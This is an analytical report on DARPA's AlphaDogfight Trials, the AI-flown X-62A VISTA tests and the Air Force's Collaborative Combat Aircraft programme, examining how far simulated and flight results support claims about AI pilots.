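# The AlphaDogfight Trials and the AI-flown X-62A as evidence about military AI

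## What DARPA set out to test, and the rules of the simulated contest

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a contest between artificial-intelligence programs, each flying a simulated fighter jet in one-on-one combat. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US military, ran them from September 2019 to August 2020. In the concluding event, a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. Under a larger DARPA effort, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), such programs began flying a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, in December 2022. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16, and it carried pilots who could take over. People now regularly cite both the trials and the flights in arguments about autonomous weapons and the speed of future wars. How well they support those arguments depends a good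 deal on what DARPA wanted to find out and how the simulator scored the fights.

### Why a dogfight

A dogfight is close air combat in which each pilot manoeuvres to aim weapons at an aircraft they can see. Pilots developed dogfighting in the First World War, and they usually try to get behind the enemy. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) lists some of its principles, including balancing speed against altitude and not overshooting the target. According to the survey, pilots first fought widely beyond visual range, at long distance with sensors and missiles, during the Vietnam War, and such fighting has since come to dominate air combat.

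DARPA's launch announcement, *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), conceded that dogfighting "should be rare in the future". The agency chose it anyway, partly because fighter pilots earn one another's trust through dogfight training, which they begin as soon as they can take off, navigate and land. Software would have to pass the same test to earn the same trust. Dogfighting was also a practical choice because, although it is fast and hard to predict, it has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and physics limits what either aircraft can do.

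Pilots already relied on some automation, such as autopilots and systems that keep an aircraft from hitting the ground, but these follow fixed rules. DARPA's special notice to developers, *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) AlphaDogfight Trials* (2019), presented the dogfight as a step from that kind of automation towards crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together. The dogfight was a good proving exercise because it has a single opponent in plain view and a clear ending, but those features also make it a poor sample of modern air war.

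### ACE and its planned path

In ACE, the human pilot sets the overall strategy, picks targets and chooses weapons, while software handles the details of manoeuvre. DARPA's programme description, *ACE*, says pilots must be able to trust the software in a dogfight before the work moves on to engagements beyond visual range. The programme was meant to build that trust more than to win dogfights. When DARPA (2020) announced the contractors who would write ACE's combat software, Tim Grayson, who directed the responsible office, said the programme was ultimately about a protocol for teaching humans to trust autonomy.

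To measure pilots' trust in the AI, the program put test pilots in an L-29 jet trainer with cockpit sensors that recorded their physiological responses. According to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*, a safety pilot in the front seat made the control inputs that the AI called for, so the pilot being studied experienced the flight as if the AI were flying.

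DARPA planned for the software to fight first in simulation, then on small drones, and finally on a full-size jet. In the spring of 2021 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator, expected drone dogfights later that year and fights with an L-39 jet trainer in late 2023 and 2024. DARPA planned these stages because software trained in simulators had a known weakness. The War Zone quotes Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who managed ACE, as saying that earlier efforts had proved brittle in the move out of simulation because some solutions relied too heavily on its digital artefacts. DARPA later skipped the drones and went straight to the X-62A. It estimated in *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved a year or more.

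The AlphaDogfight Trials came before all this and were formally separate from ACE. DARPA wanted to widen the pool of developers before it awarded the main contracts. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who worked on the contest at the laboratory, list three questions it was meant to answer: whether an AI algorithm could learn to fight within visual range, whether DARPA could draw in companies from outside the usual defence industry, and whether a competition could speed up development. Only the first is about what the software can do, and it covers whether an algorithm can learn the skill at all, not whether it would win a real fight.

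### How an agent learns to fight

An agent here is software that reads the state of the fight and issues flight commands. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), which describes Lockheed Martin's entry, reports that the eight teams' methods ranged from hand-written rules to fully machine-learned systems. Lockheed Martin used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent takes an action, and the simulator returns the new situation and a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, to increase its total reward. Later rewards count for less. Lockheed Martin's system multiplied a reward's value by 0.99 for each step into the future, so at 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds away counted for about 37% of an immediate one.

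An untrained agent almost never scores a hit, so it has nothing to learn from. One remedy is reward shaping, in which designers add smaller rewards for useful behaviour such as getting behind the opponent. This lets them use pilots' knowledge, but DeMay and colleagues warn that it often encourages unintended behaviour and can keep the agent from finding better solutions. They preferred a curriculum, a series of easier tasks that gradually approach the real one.

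An agent also needs opponents, and in self-play these are copies or earlier versions of itself. The laboratory's training system, the Coliseum, kept a store of frozen past agents. The newest agent fought them until it won often enough, then the system added a copy of it to the store and continued training. The system chose stronger past versions more often, measuring skill with the Elo ratings used in chess. Self-play needs no recordings of human pilots, and an agent could fight a great many times because the simulator ran faster than real time. Even so, each of Lockheed Martin's basic flying policies took up to a month to train.

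### Eight teams and a ladder of opponents

The eight teams announced by DARPA (2019) included a university research institute (Georgia Tech), small firms such as Heron Systems and physicsAI, and Lockheed Martin. There was no prize money. The laboratory supplied practice opponents of increasing difficulty. The simplest, nicknamed Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. Another followed a script, choosing a set response based on the state of the fight. If an opponent was closing from behind, for instance, it could brake sharply to make the pursuer overshoot. The most advanced, AlphaMav0, had learned by self-play.

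Work began on 30 September 2019. In Trial 1, in November 2019, and Trial 2, in January 2020, the teams' agents fought only the laboratory's agents. DARPA originally planned to handicap these opponents by limiting their engine power, turning force and manoeuvre in the first trial and only their power in the second. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (2020) records that the simulated aircraft changed from an F-15 in the first trial to an F-16 in the second. The pandemic then delayed the final, and the organisers used the time to add a scrimmage in May 2020, in which the teams' agents fought one another for the first time.

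Trial 3 ran online from 18 to 20 August 2020. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020), the teams faced five laboratory agents on the first day and each other in a round robin on the second. On the third, the top four competed in a knockout, and the winner then fought a human pilot, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Some round-robin fights began with one side at an advantage. The knockout rounds, of 20 fights each, and the five fights against the pilot all started from neutral positions.

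### What the agents and the pilot could see

The flight model was JSBSim, open-source software that computes how an aircraft moves in response to its controls. Each agent set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle directly, 50 times per simulated second, whereas agents in much earlier research chose from a menu of manoeuvres. It received its own position, motion and condition, as well as its opponent's position, velocity, orientation and remaining health. Pope and colleagues state that this information contained no simulated sensor noise. No real fighter pilot knows this much about an enemy, and DeMay and colleagues themselves count "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features.

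The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset, which let him look around for his opponent much as he would in a cockpit. The designers tried to give him the same information as the agent. His display showed the distance and closing speed, included an icon pointing towards the other aircraft when it was out of view, and flashed red when he was taking hits. He still had to read the display and respond with stick and throttle, whereas the agent received exact numbers directly.

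### The scoring rule

The simulator counted a hit, with no bullet fired, whenever the opponent was inside the weapon engagement zone, a cone 2° wide that extended from the aircraft's nose and covered distances from 500 to 3,000 feet. To score, an agent had to keep its nose within 1° of the target, which allowed an error to either side of about 52 feet at 3,000 feet and about 9 feet at 500 feet.

Inside the zone, damage built up at a rate that depended on the distance *d* in feet:

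damage per second = (3000 − *d*) / 2500

The damage rate was zero at the far edge, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1.0 at 500 feet. The gun did no damage at ranges under 500 feet. Both aircraft started with a health of 1.0, and the fight ended when either reached zero. An aircraft that dropped below the altitude floor of 1,000 feet lost immediately. If both were still flying after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

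The consequences show up in a head-on pass. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other with a combined closing speed of *v* feet per second, and one of them holds its nose on target all the way in. It crosses the 2,500 feet of the zone in 2,500/*v* seconds. The damage rate climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over that distance, so it averages one half, and the total damage is

½ × 2,500/*v* = 1,250/*v*

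At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second (about 850 miles per hour, or 425 for each aircraft), a single two-second pass with perfect aim does exactly 1.0 damage, enough to destroy an undamaged opponent. At 1,500 feet per second, the same aim would do 0.83, and the opponent would survive.

The other aircraft can shoot back, since the two are pointing at each other. If it gets its nose on target 0.4 seconds (20 control steps) late, when they are 2,500 feet apart, and then holds its aim perfectly, it deals 0.96 damage before it is destroyed. The winner survives with 4% of its health, so those 20 steps decide the fight. Nearly two-thirds of the damage comes in the last 1,000 feet, where the cone is narrowest and the aim is hardest to hold.

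A traditional attack from behind still works under this rule. An aircraft that stays 1,500 feet behind its target and holds its aim needs about 1.7 seconds for a kill, and the target cannot return fire. But the formula ignores the direction of the shot, so firing from behind earns no extra damage, and two aircraft that start on equal terms will usually pass each other nose to nose before either can get behind the other. Training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the risk of collision, but the damage formula includes no penalty for that risk.

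The simulator's training reward encouraged the same behavior. Pope and colleagues define it as the opponent's accumulated damage averaged over the full 300 seconds, or zero if the agent's own aircraft is destroyed. If the damage stands for the rest of the period, a kill after ten seconds earns about 0.97 and one after 150 seconds only about 0.5. Teams could write their own training rewards, and Lockheed Martin did. Its agent switched between three policies. Two of these, the "shooters", earned reward for pointing at the target and hitting it, but nothing extra for being behind it. Both learned to attack from every side, including head on.

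The organisers' choice of rule therefore rewarded precise head-on fire. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also simulates dogfights in JSBSim, but with a gun zone 8° wide that reaches out to 3.5 kilometres, or about 11,500 feet. An aircraft in that zone has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each simulation step, or 96% over two steps. The chance is the same at any distance within the zone, and an agent would gain far less from holding its aim to within a degree for two seconds than it would under DARPA's rule.

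## The 2020 simulation result and how far it carries

Heron Systems' agent, Falco, won the contest mainly with the head-on attacks that the scoring rule favoured. Nobody at Heron programmed that tactic; Falco learned it by training against other agents in the same simulator that scored the final. The 5–0 result therefore needs to be interpreted with care before it counts as evidence about flying real aircraft.

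### How Heron trained Falco

Heron had about 30 employees, and most of what outsiders know about Falco's design comes from interviews with them. Brett Darcey, the company's vice president, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that Falco learned by proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps each change to the agent's policy small. The team had started with another method, soft actor-critic, but switched in February or March 2020 when its agents stopped improving. The reward depended mostly on the angle between Falco's nose and the target, and on the distance to the target.

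Heron built a league of 102 agents as practice opponents, varying their rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, credits this variety with making the agent robust against any opponent, including the human. Training took about five weeks.

Press accounts often credit Falco with 4 billion practice fights. The news site DIGIT reported 4 billion simulations, and Aviation Week wrote of billions of dogfights. Darcey said the 4 billion were time steps, which he thought lasted a tenth of a second each, and that Falco had 31 years of flight time. Those figures do not quite agree, since 4 billion tenths of a second is just under 13 years. But on either figure, Falco cannot have fought billions of times, because even 31 years divided among 4 billion fights would allow only a quarter of a second for each.

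Darcey also theorizes that the head-on attack emerged because the league's agents, as they improved at traditional dogfighting, became so hard to hit from behind that many fights ended in draws. The agents that kept winning opened with a head-on shot and then tried to set up more of them. Heron spread this tactic by selecting the agents that won.

Falco adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, while Bell estimates that most rival agents did so 50 times a second. Bell thinks the slower rate helped, because Falco had to choose a path that would keep the target in its sights for the next three seconds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* attributed part of the win to adjustments on a "nanosecond level", but Falco's adjustments were about 100 million nanoseconds apart.

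### Lockheed Martin's agent

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, came second. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes its whole method, which makes it worth examining here. Its design differed from that of Heron's agent, Falco, and we can't infer from it how Falco worked.

PHANG-MAN had two layers. The lower layer contained three separately trained policies, each of which could fly the aircraft. The upper layer was a selector that chose between them ten times a second. All four learned by soft actor-critic, the method Heron had abandoned. This method rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for doing well, so that it explores more.

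One policy, called Control Zone, tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. Pilots helped to design its shaped reward, which included this term for position:

reward = (*θ* − 2) × *S* − *θ* + 1

Here *θ* is the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, scaled so that 180° counts as 1. *S* is a smooth switch that is close to 0 when the agent is behind the opponent and close to 1 when in front. Behind the opponent, the formula reduces to 1 − *θ*, which gives 1 for aiming straight at the target and 0 for facing directly away. In front, it reduces to −1 wherever the agent aims. Other terms rewarded hits and penalised flying too low or overshooting.

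The two shooter policies were trained without the position term, so they learned to attack head on. The Aggressive Shooter received more reward for hits at closer range, down to about 1,000 feet. The Conservative Shooter received about the same reward across most of the gun's range, so it favoured holding a scoring position over landing the most damaging shot.

Lockheed Martin then froze all three policies and trained the selector to choose among them for up to a week. The selector's reward roughly followed the contest's damage rule. In testing, the selector beat each opponent at least as often as the best single policy did.

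The agent first trained against easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added harder opponents, including earlier versions of PHANG-MAN and imitations of rival teams' agents. In all, it trained against 30 opponents, in addition to self-play. The system scheduled more fights against difficult opponents, but no opponent accounted for more than 11.7% of the fights. To choose its entry, the team tested each version in 300 fights, 100 against each of three opponents. The earliest version won 52 more fights than it lost, and the version that entered the final won 134 more than it lost.

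The developers also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth when it ran on a different type of graphics processor. At 50 commands a second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss, which shows how narrowly some of these fights were decided. The team fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places.

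### The scores

In the semi-finals, Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in kills and Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Falco scored 213 kills against other agents across the event and died 16 times.

The final was closer than its score suggests. Pope and colleagues report that PHANG-MAN landed 7% more shots than Falco, but from farther away, where each shot did less damage. In most fights, Falco destroyed PHANG-MAN in the first head-on exchange but had little health left. PHANG-MAN seemed to break off its attack inside 800 feet, while Falco continued. The developers suspect that two training choices were responsible. They had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the agent more shooting practice, and they had never included the opponent's remaining health in the agent's inputs.

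Lockheed Martin's published reward formulas suggest another cause. The selector could gain up to 5 points for having the opponent in its sights and lose up to 5 when the opponent had it in theirs. But as the aircraft got closer, the reward faded out at around 1,000 feet and the penalty only at around 400. At 800 feet, a hit gained the selector about 0.09 points, while being hit still lost it nearly 5. Breaking off made sense under those formulas, but it was a poor choice under the contest's damage rule. So some of Heron's margin probably reflects a flaw in Lockheed Martin's training.

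When PHANG-MAN survived the first pass, it could generally gain and hold the better position. Darcey remembers the match differently, and says that when opponents refused the head-on pass, Falco got behind them and shot them. The final is good evidence that Falco was the better head-on shot, but weaker evidence that it was the better all-round dogfighter.

Falco's human opponent, call sign "Banger", flew for the District of Columbia Air National Guard and had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He lost 5–0 without scoring a hit. DeMay and colleagues describe quick kills at the merge, the moment when the two aircraft meet and pass. Pressman (2020) reports in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won* that when Banger dodged, Falco twisted round behind him more easily than a human pilot could. Banger lasted longest in the fifth fight, when he turned hard out of Falco's plane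 of motion and took the fight down to the altitude floor. Going low was reasonable to try, since Bell says that in earlier trials Heron's agents had flown into the floor in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had since trained the fault out.

Lockheed Martin's agent also won 5–0, against a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course whom Pope and colleagues do not name. It took shots from head on and from the side, and exploited the pilot's mistakes. Because two quite different designs won every round against their human opponents, Heron's result is unlikely to have been a fluke of one company's software. However, both agents had the same advantages over the human pilots.

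DARPA and the laboratory that ran the contest both give the score as 5–0, but in a prominent article, *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) writes that the agent beat an experienced pilot 15–0. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, adapted the article from his book *Four Battlegrounds*. He gives no source for the figure in the article.

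### Was Falco the better pilot?

Some of the contest's limits weaken the claim that Falco flew better than Banger, because they offer another explanation for its win. The most serious is that Falco had perfect state information. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, said in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the adversary is doing. Pilots watch for tiny changes in the direction of the other aircraft's lift, which reveal its next move. The simulator gave Falco the opponent's exact orientation, so it never had to work this out by watching.

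Darcey concedes that the advantage was great, but replies that the aim was only to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously. Heron could also point out that every agent received the same data and Falco still beat the others by a wide margin. That is a fair argument for Falco's skill relative to other software, but not relative to a human. Nobody reran the match with noisy or delayed data to see how much the 5–0 score would change.

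The headset was a handicap too. Heron's developers told The Decoder that Banger had to rely on his eyes in a low-resolution display (*Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*). But in the fifth fight he pulled several turns at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity, which would have taken a heavy toll on him in a real jet. The simulator probably made it harder for him to see but spared him that physical strain, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

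Banger was also held back by habits from his training. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit gunshots to angles of no more than 135°, which excludes shooting nose to nose. Banger told Aviation Week that he might not be comfortable flying where he could hit something, "and the AI would exploit that." DARPA's Dan Javorsek observed that both aircraft were routinely breaking these limits, so Banger did not simply stick to the rules, but he had just a few minutes to unlearn habits that Falco never had. An enemy with such an agent would have the same advantage over other Air Force pilots, who train under the same rules. But that advantage is not the same as better flying, and better training might remove it.

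The simulator also did not penalize Falco for the danger of its winning tactic. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, and that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck the engine. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, an aircraft that makes its kill at 500 feet has 0.4 seconds to avoid the wreckage. If the simulator had counted such losses, some of Falco's wins might have been draws, with both aircraft lost.

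Bell answered that Heron could tune the agent to value its own safety more. He also told Sandboxx News that Falco would take a head-on pass if it saw a 51% chance of a kill. That makes sense in a tournament, where a narrow win counts as much as a safe one. For an air force, taking such passes could mean losing almost one aircraft for each one shot down, which would be ruinous with crewed jets and perhaps tolerable with cheap uncrewed ones. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him against a single adversary. A more cautious Falco might still have beaten him, but the contest did not test one.

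Finally, five fights against one pilot is a small sample. Even if Falco's true chance of winning each fight had been only 55%, it would have swept all five about one time in 20. How the fights went is stronger evidence than the score, because Banger never landed a hit, and Lockheed Martin's sweep also supports the result. But the rules barred the agents from learning during the event, while Banger could change tactics, and he did best in his last fight. With 50 fights, he might have found a weakness, or he might have kept losing but lasted longer each time.

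Even with these limits, the result is good evidence that Falco could aim a fighter more precisely than an expert human could in this simulator. It is much less clear whether Falco was also the better tactician.

### What the contest left out

Other limits restrict what Falco's win applies to but do not diminish it. The aircraft had guns and no missiles, and the agents did not have to decide when to fire, because the simulator counted damage automatically whenever the aim was good. Bell admits that this spared Heron from training Falco to pull a trigger, for which data is "really sparse". The result has no bearing on missile combat, though DARPA could reply that a guns-only fight forces the close manoeuvring it wanted to study.

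Each fight also had a single opponent, which the simulator had in effect already identified as hostile. Falco never had to find an enemy, tell it apart from a friend or an airliner, or judge whether to attack. DARPA left these tasks out on purpose. DARPA's Tim Grayson called dogfighting a "closed-world problem" that an algorithm can learn well, and said machines were still a long way from making the intuitive decisions of battle management. Javorsek hoped to scale the agents up to two-against-one and two-against-two fights. Darcey expected this to be difficult because Falco could not take input from anyone, and if it expected a human wingman to make head-on passes, it would respond badly when the wingman refused.

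The people running the event described the result more cautiously than many headlines did. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek said that the AI had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment". According to Pressman, he told reporters that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. He estimated that even a finished system would need about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-15 or F-16. But he did not doubt where the technology was heading, and asked how today's fighter pilots differed from horse-mounted cavalry.

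Justin Mock, the fighter pilot who commentated on the event, called Falco's aim "superhuman" but warned, according to Aviation Today, that the simulation was very different from real F-16 training. He was satisfied that the AI worked, but only for "this specific scenario", according to an excerpt in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Rise of A.I. Fighter Pilots* (2022).

Shield AI, which develops AI pilots for military aircraft, bought Heron in 2021. Shield AI's chief executive, Ryan Tseng, told Janes that Heron had built the most advanced AI pilot for fighter aircraft in the United States. The companies said they would put such software into existing and future military aircraft.

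## AI in real fighter jets: the X-62A flights and what followed

Falco's win did not show whether a learned agent could control a real jet, which never behaves exactly like its computer model. DARPA's ACE programme began testing this in December 2022 with the X-62A VISTA, which was unusually well suited to carrying untrusted software.

### How an agent flies the X-62A

The X-62A began as a two-seat F-16D. Its VISTA Simulation System makes it handle like other aircraft so that students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School can learn how those aircraft fly (The Aviationist, *AF Secretary Kendall Flies In AI-Controlled X-62 VISTA at Edwards AFB*, 2024). Engineers later added the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation, which lets software fly the jet.

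Agents in the 2020 contest set the simulated control surfaces directly. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that agents in ACE instead worked the stick, rudder and throttle. An F-16's flight computer calculates how to move the surfaces in response to the stick. The X-62A adds another layer. Lockheed Martin's Que Harris, quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, said that agents send commands to the jet as if to a simulated model of it. Engineers can therefore swap agents within minutes.

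The simulation system also confines experiments to part of the F-16's normal range of speeds and manoeuvres. This leaves the safety pilot room to recover the aircraft, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022). If an agent strays outside the permitted range, automatic "safety trips" switch it off and the jet handles like an ordinary F-16 again. The trips also guard against collisions with the ground or other aircraft, and restrict the use of weapons. The safety pilot can disconnect the agent at any time.

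These protections made it reasonable to fly unproven software, but they also kept the agents from using the F-16's full performance.

### The first flights, against simulated opponents

The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 AI flights of the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022, split between two programmes. ACE's agents dogfought simulated aircraft, while agents from the laboratory's own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, fought simulated aircraft one-on-one beyond visual range. AI agents have therefore practised long-range combat in the X-62A for as long as they have practised dogfighting in it.

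EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory supplied ACE's agents. DARPA varied the starting positions, the opponents and the simulated weapons. Ryan Hefron, the Air Force officer who then managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations. He did not specify the differences, which matter because earlier agents had often failed outside the simulator.

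By September 2023, ACE had made 21 flights, and its engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, reprogramming the agents almost daily. The number of changed lines shows how quickly the team could respond to what it found, but it is a poor measure of how much the agents improved, because a neural network's skill is stored in its numerical weights rather than its code.

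### Against a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these flights the first such tests in the air. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

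The 1,200 miles per hour was probably the jets' combined closing speed. If so, they were approaching each other at 1,760 feet a second and were a little over a second from meeting. The 2,000 feet between them was still four times the minimum that Air Force training rules require, while Falco had sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponents.

An official in DARPA's video about the tests said that the agents broke no training rules. Those rules prohibited Falco's head-on gun attack. The attack would also have achieved little, because under the 2020 damage formula, an agent that aimed perfectly from 3,000 feet and broke off at 2,000 feet would have done about 11% of the damage needed for a kill.

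The X-62A team developed new methods for training and testing agents to avoid collisions, follow combat training rules and fire only when the path was clear, according to a Defense Department statement in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. This partly answers the complaint that Falco won by flying in a way no air force would allow.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the statement covers only the dogfights, not all 21 flights, and Kohler doesn't say how often the automatic trips activated.

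### No published score

Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has published a win-loss record. DefenseScoop asked whether the AI had beaten the human pilot, but the Defense Department had not answered by the time the article appeared.

Several sources have nevertheless suggested that the AI was winning. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that DARPA had briefed him on fights between crewed and uncrewed fighters, and that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not say how the test was structured or whether the fights took place in the air. The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that some versions of the AI being tested on the X-62A were already beating human pilots. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, told TWZ that its fighter AI wins 99.9% of engagements, but this figure means little unless we know the opponents and the rules.

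These remarks make it plausible that the agents often won. But even a published score would be hard to interpret, because the agents still had perfect state information. Search explains that the X-62A's agents received the opponent's data directly, in fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data per second, which software must first turn into a picture of the fight. He adds that the tests did not include uncooperative adversaries or contested conditions, such as the loss of satellite navigation.

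The flights are therefore good evidence that learned software can safely control a fighter close to another aircraft, but not that it would beat a human pilot in combat.

### Can anyone certify a learned pilot?

When DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024, James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said that neither civil nor military authorities yet had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems, those on which safe flight depends. Engineers can't inspect a neural network rule by rule, as they can conventional software, and testing alone would take far too long. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous control system could take hundreds of billions of hours. Even 100 billion hours would take a thousand aircraft, flying day and night, more than 11,000 years.

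A more promising approach is to leave the network unverified and have a simpler system keep the jet within safe limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a system on the X-62A. Their software continually predicts what would happen if the jet began a preset recovery manoeuvre at that moment. If the recovery would stay comfortably within every limit, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the software blends in more of the recovery, and it takes over completely at the limit. In a dive towards an altitude floor, for example, the pilot would feel the jet start to pull out before it was too late.

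The team flew 14 test scenarios in September 2024. Pilots deliberately tried to exceed limits on g-force, altitude and position, and the software stopped them every time. Because the pilots were human, the tests do not show how the software handles a learned agent that finds unusual ways to fly. The software also needs limits that engineers can express mathematically, which is easy for an altitude floor but not for a rule against shooting at the wrong aircraft.

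Valpiani's statement still seems to hold. The Air Force and DARPA reported no certification route when they announced the 2026 AI flights, and the F-16s that learned agents flew that year still carried pilots. An air force can approve an experiment without certifying the software when a safety pilot is aboard, so the lack of a certification route matters more for uncrewed fighters.

### Kendall's flight and his case for uncrewed jets

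On 2 May 2024, Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A for about an hour. The Associated Press report, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader* (2024), describes manoeuvres at more than 550 miles per hour and 5 g, and passes within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16. The Air Force's account, Hatch and Kozaitis's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, says that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls. It describes the flight as a series of test points taken from a dogfight, with the agents responding to a "simulated threat", and neither account names a winner.

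After the flight, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons. He also said humans would always oversee the use of weapons. The flight could not have shown him enough to justify the first remark. An hour of smooth manoeuvring is a reason to trust the AI's flying, but the AI did not have to work out whether the aircraft in front of it was an enemy.

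Kendall had already used ACE to argue for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters. He said ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with them. His argument was partly about speed. In December 2023 he said the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and an AI needs only a microsecond, so a human who tries to intervene will lose.

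That comparison overstates the gap. A computer may choose an action in microseconds, but Falco adjusted its controls ten times a second, and Lockheed Martin's agent sent 50 commands a second. Compared with a pilot who takes three-tenths of a second to react, those agents were about 3 and 15 times faster, not 300,000 times. The aircraft then needs time to respond, whether a human or an AI is flying it. A smaller advantage can still decide a close fight, but it does not show that human intervention always loses. That claim is weakest for long-range combat, where there may be more time to decide.

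Kendall's other argument was cost. The F-35 programme was running late and over budget, at an estimated $1.7 trillion, and crewed fighters were becoming more vulnerable. He concluded that the Air Force needed smaller, cheaper uncrewed jets, and it was planning for more than 1,000. This argument is stronger than the one about speed, but the X-62A provides little evidence for it because it is a one-of-a-kind aircraft that flies with pilots aboard.

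### CCA in late 2026

CCA moved beyond prototypes in June 2026, when the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and Anduril for the FQ-44. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, it wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) reports that the Air Force has requested $996.5 million for 2027 to start buying them and expects each to cost less than its earlier target of about $30 million.

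The Air Force is buying the "mission autonomy" software separately so it can replace the software without redesigning the aircraft. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to be the main supplier, and the Air Force plans to choose one by summer 2027.

Flight tests have also become more ambitious. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported plans for CCAs to join Exercise Emerald Flag. In October, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) described a test in which an F-22 took tactical control of Anduril's prototype. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Shield AI's Hivemind software had for the first time flown CCAs in a formation of several aircraft and carried out beyond-visual-range tactics.

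These aircraft are connected to Falco through Shield AI, which bought Heron, supplied agents for ACE and now flies Hivemind on Anduril's prototype. But ACE's agents were experimental dogfighters working a stick and throttle, while Shield AI (2026) describes Hivemind as a general product that replaces a pilot or operator, reroutes around obstacles and coordinates tactics with other aircraft. Anduril and Collins, Shield AI's two rivals for the CCA contract, were not among the companies DARPA credited with work on ACE. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) also notes that CCAs are meant to take direction from human pilots. A successful CCA flight is therefore not evidence that a learned dogfighter is ready for service, nor does the X-62A's record show that CCA software is safe.

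Uncrewed jets can also fail because of software other than the AI. A General Atomics prototype crashed in April 2026 because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. When such software fails, an uncrewed jet has nobody aboard to take over.

### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

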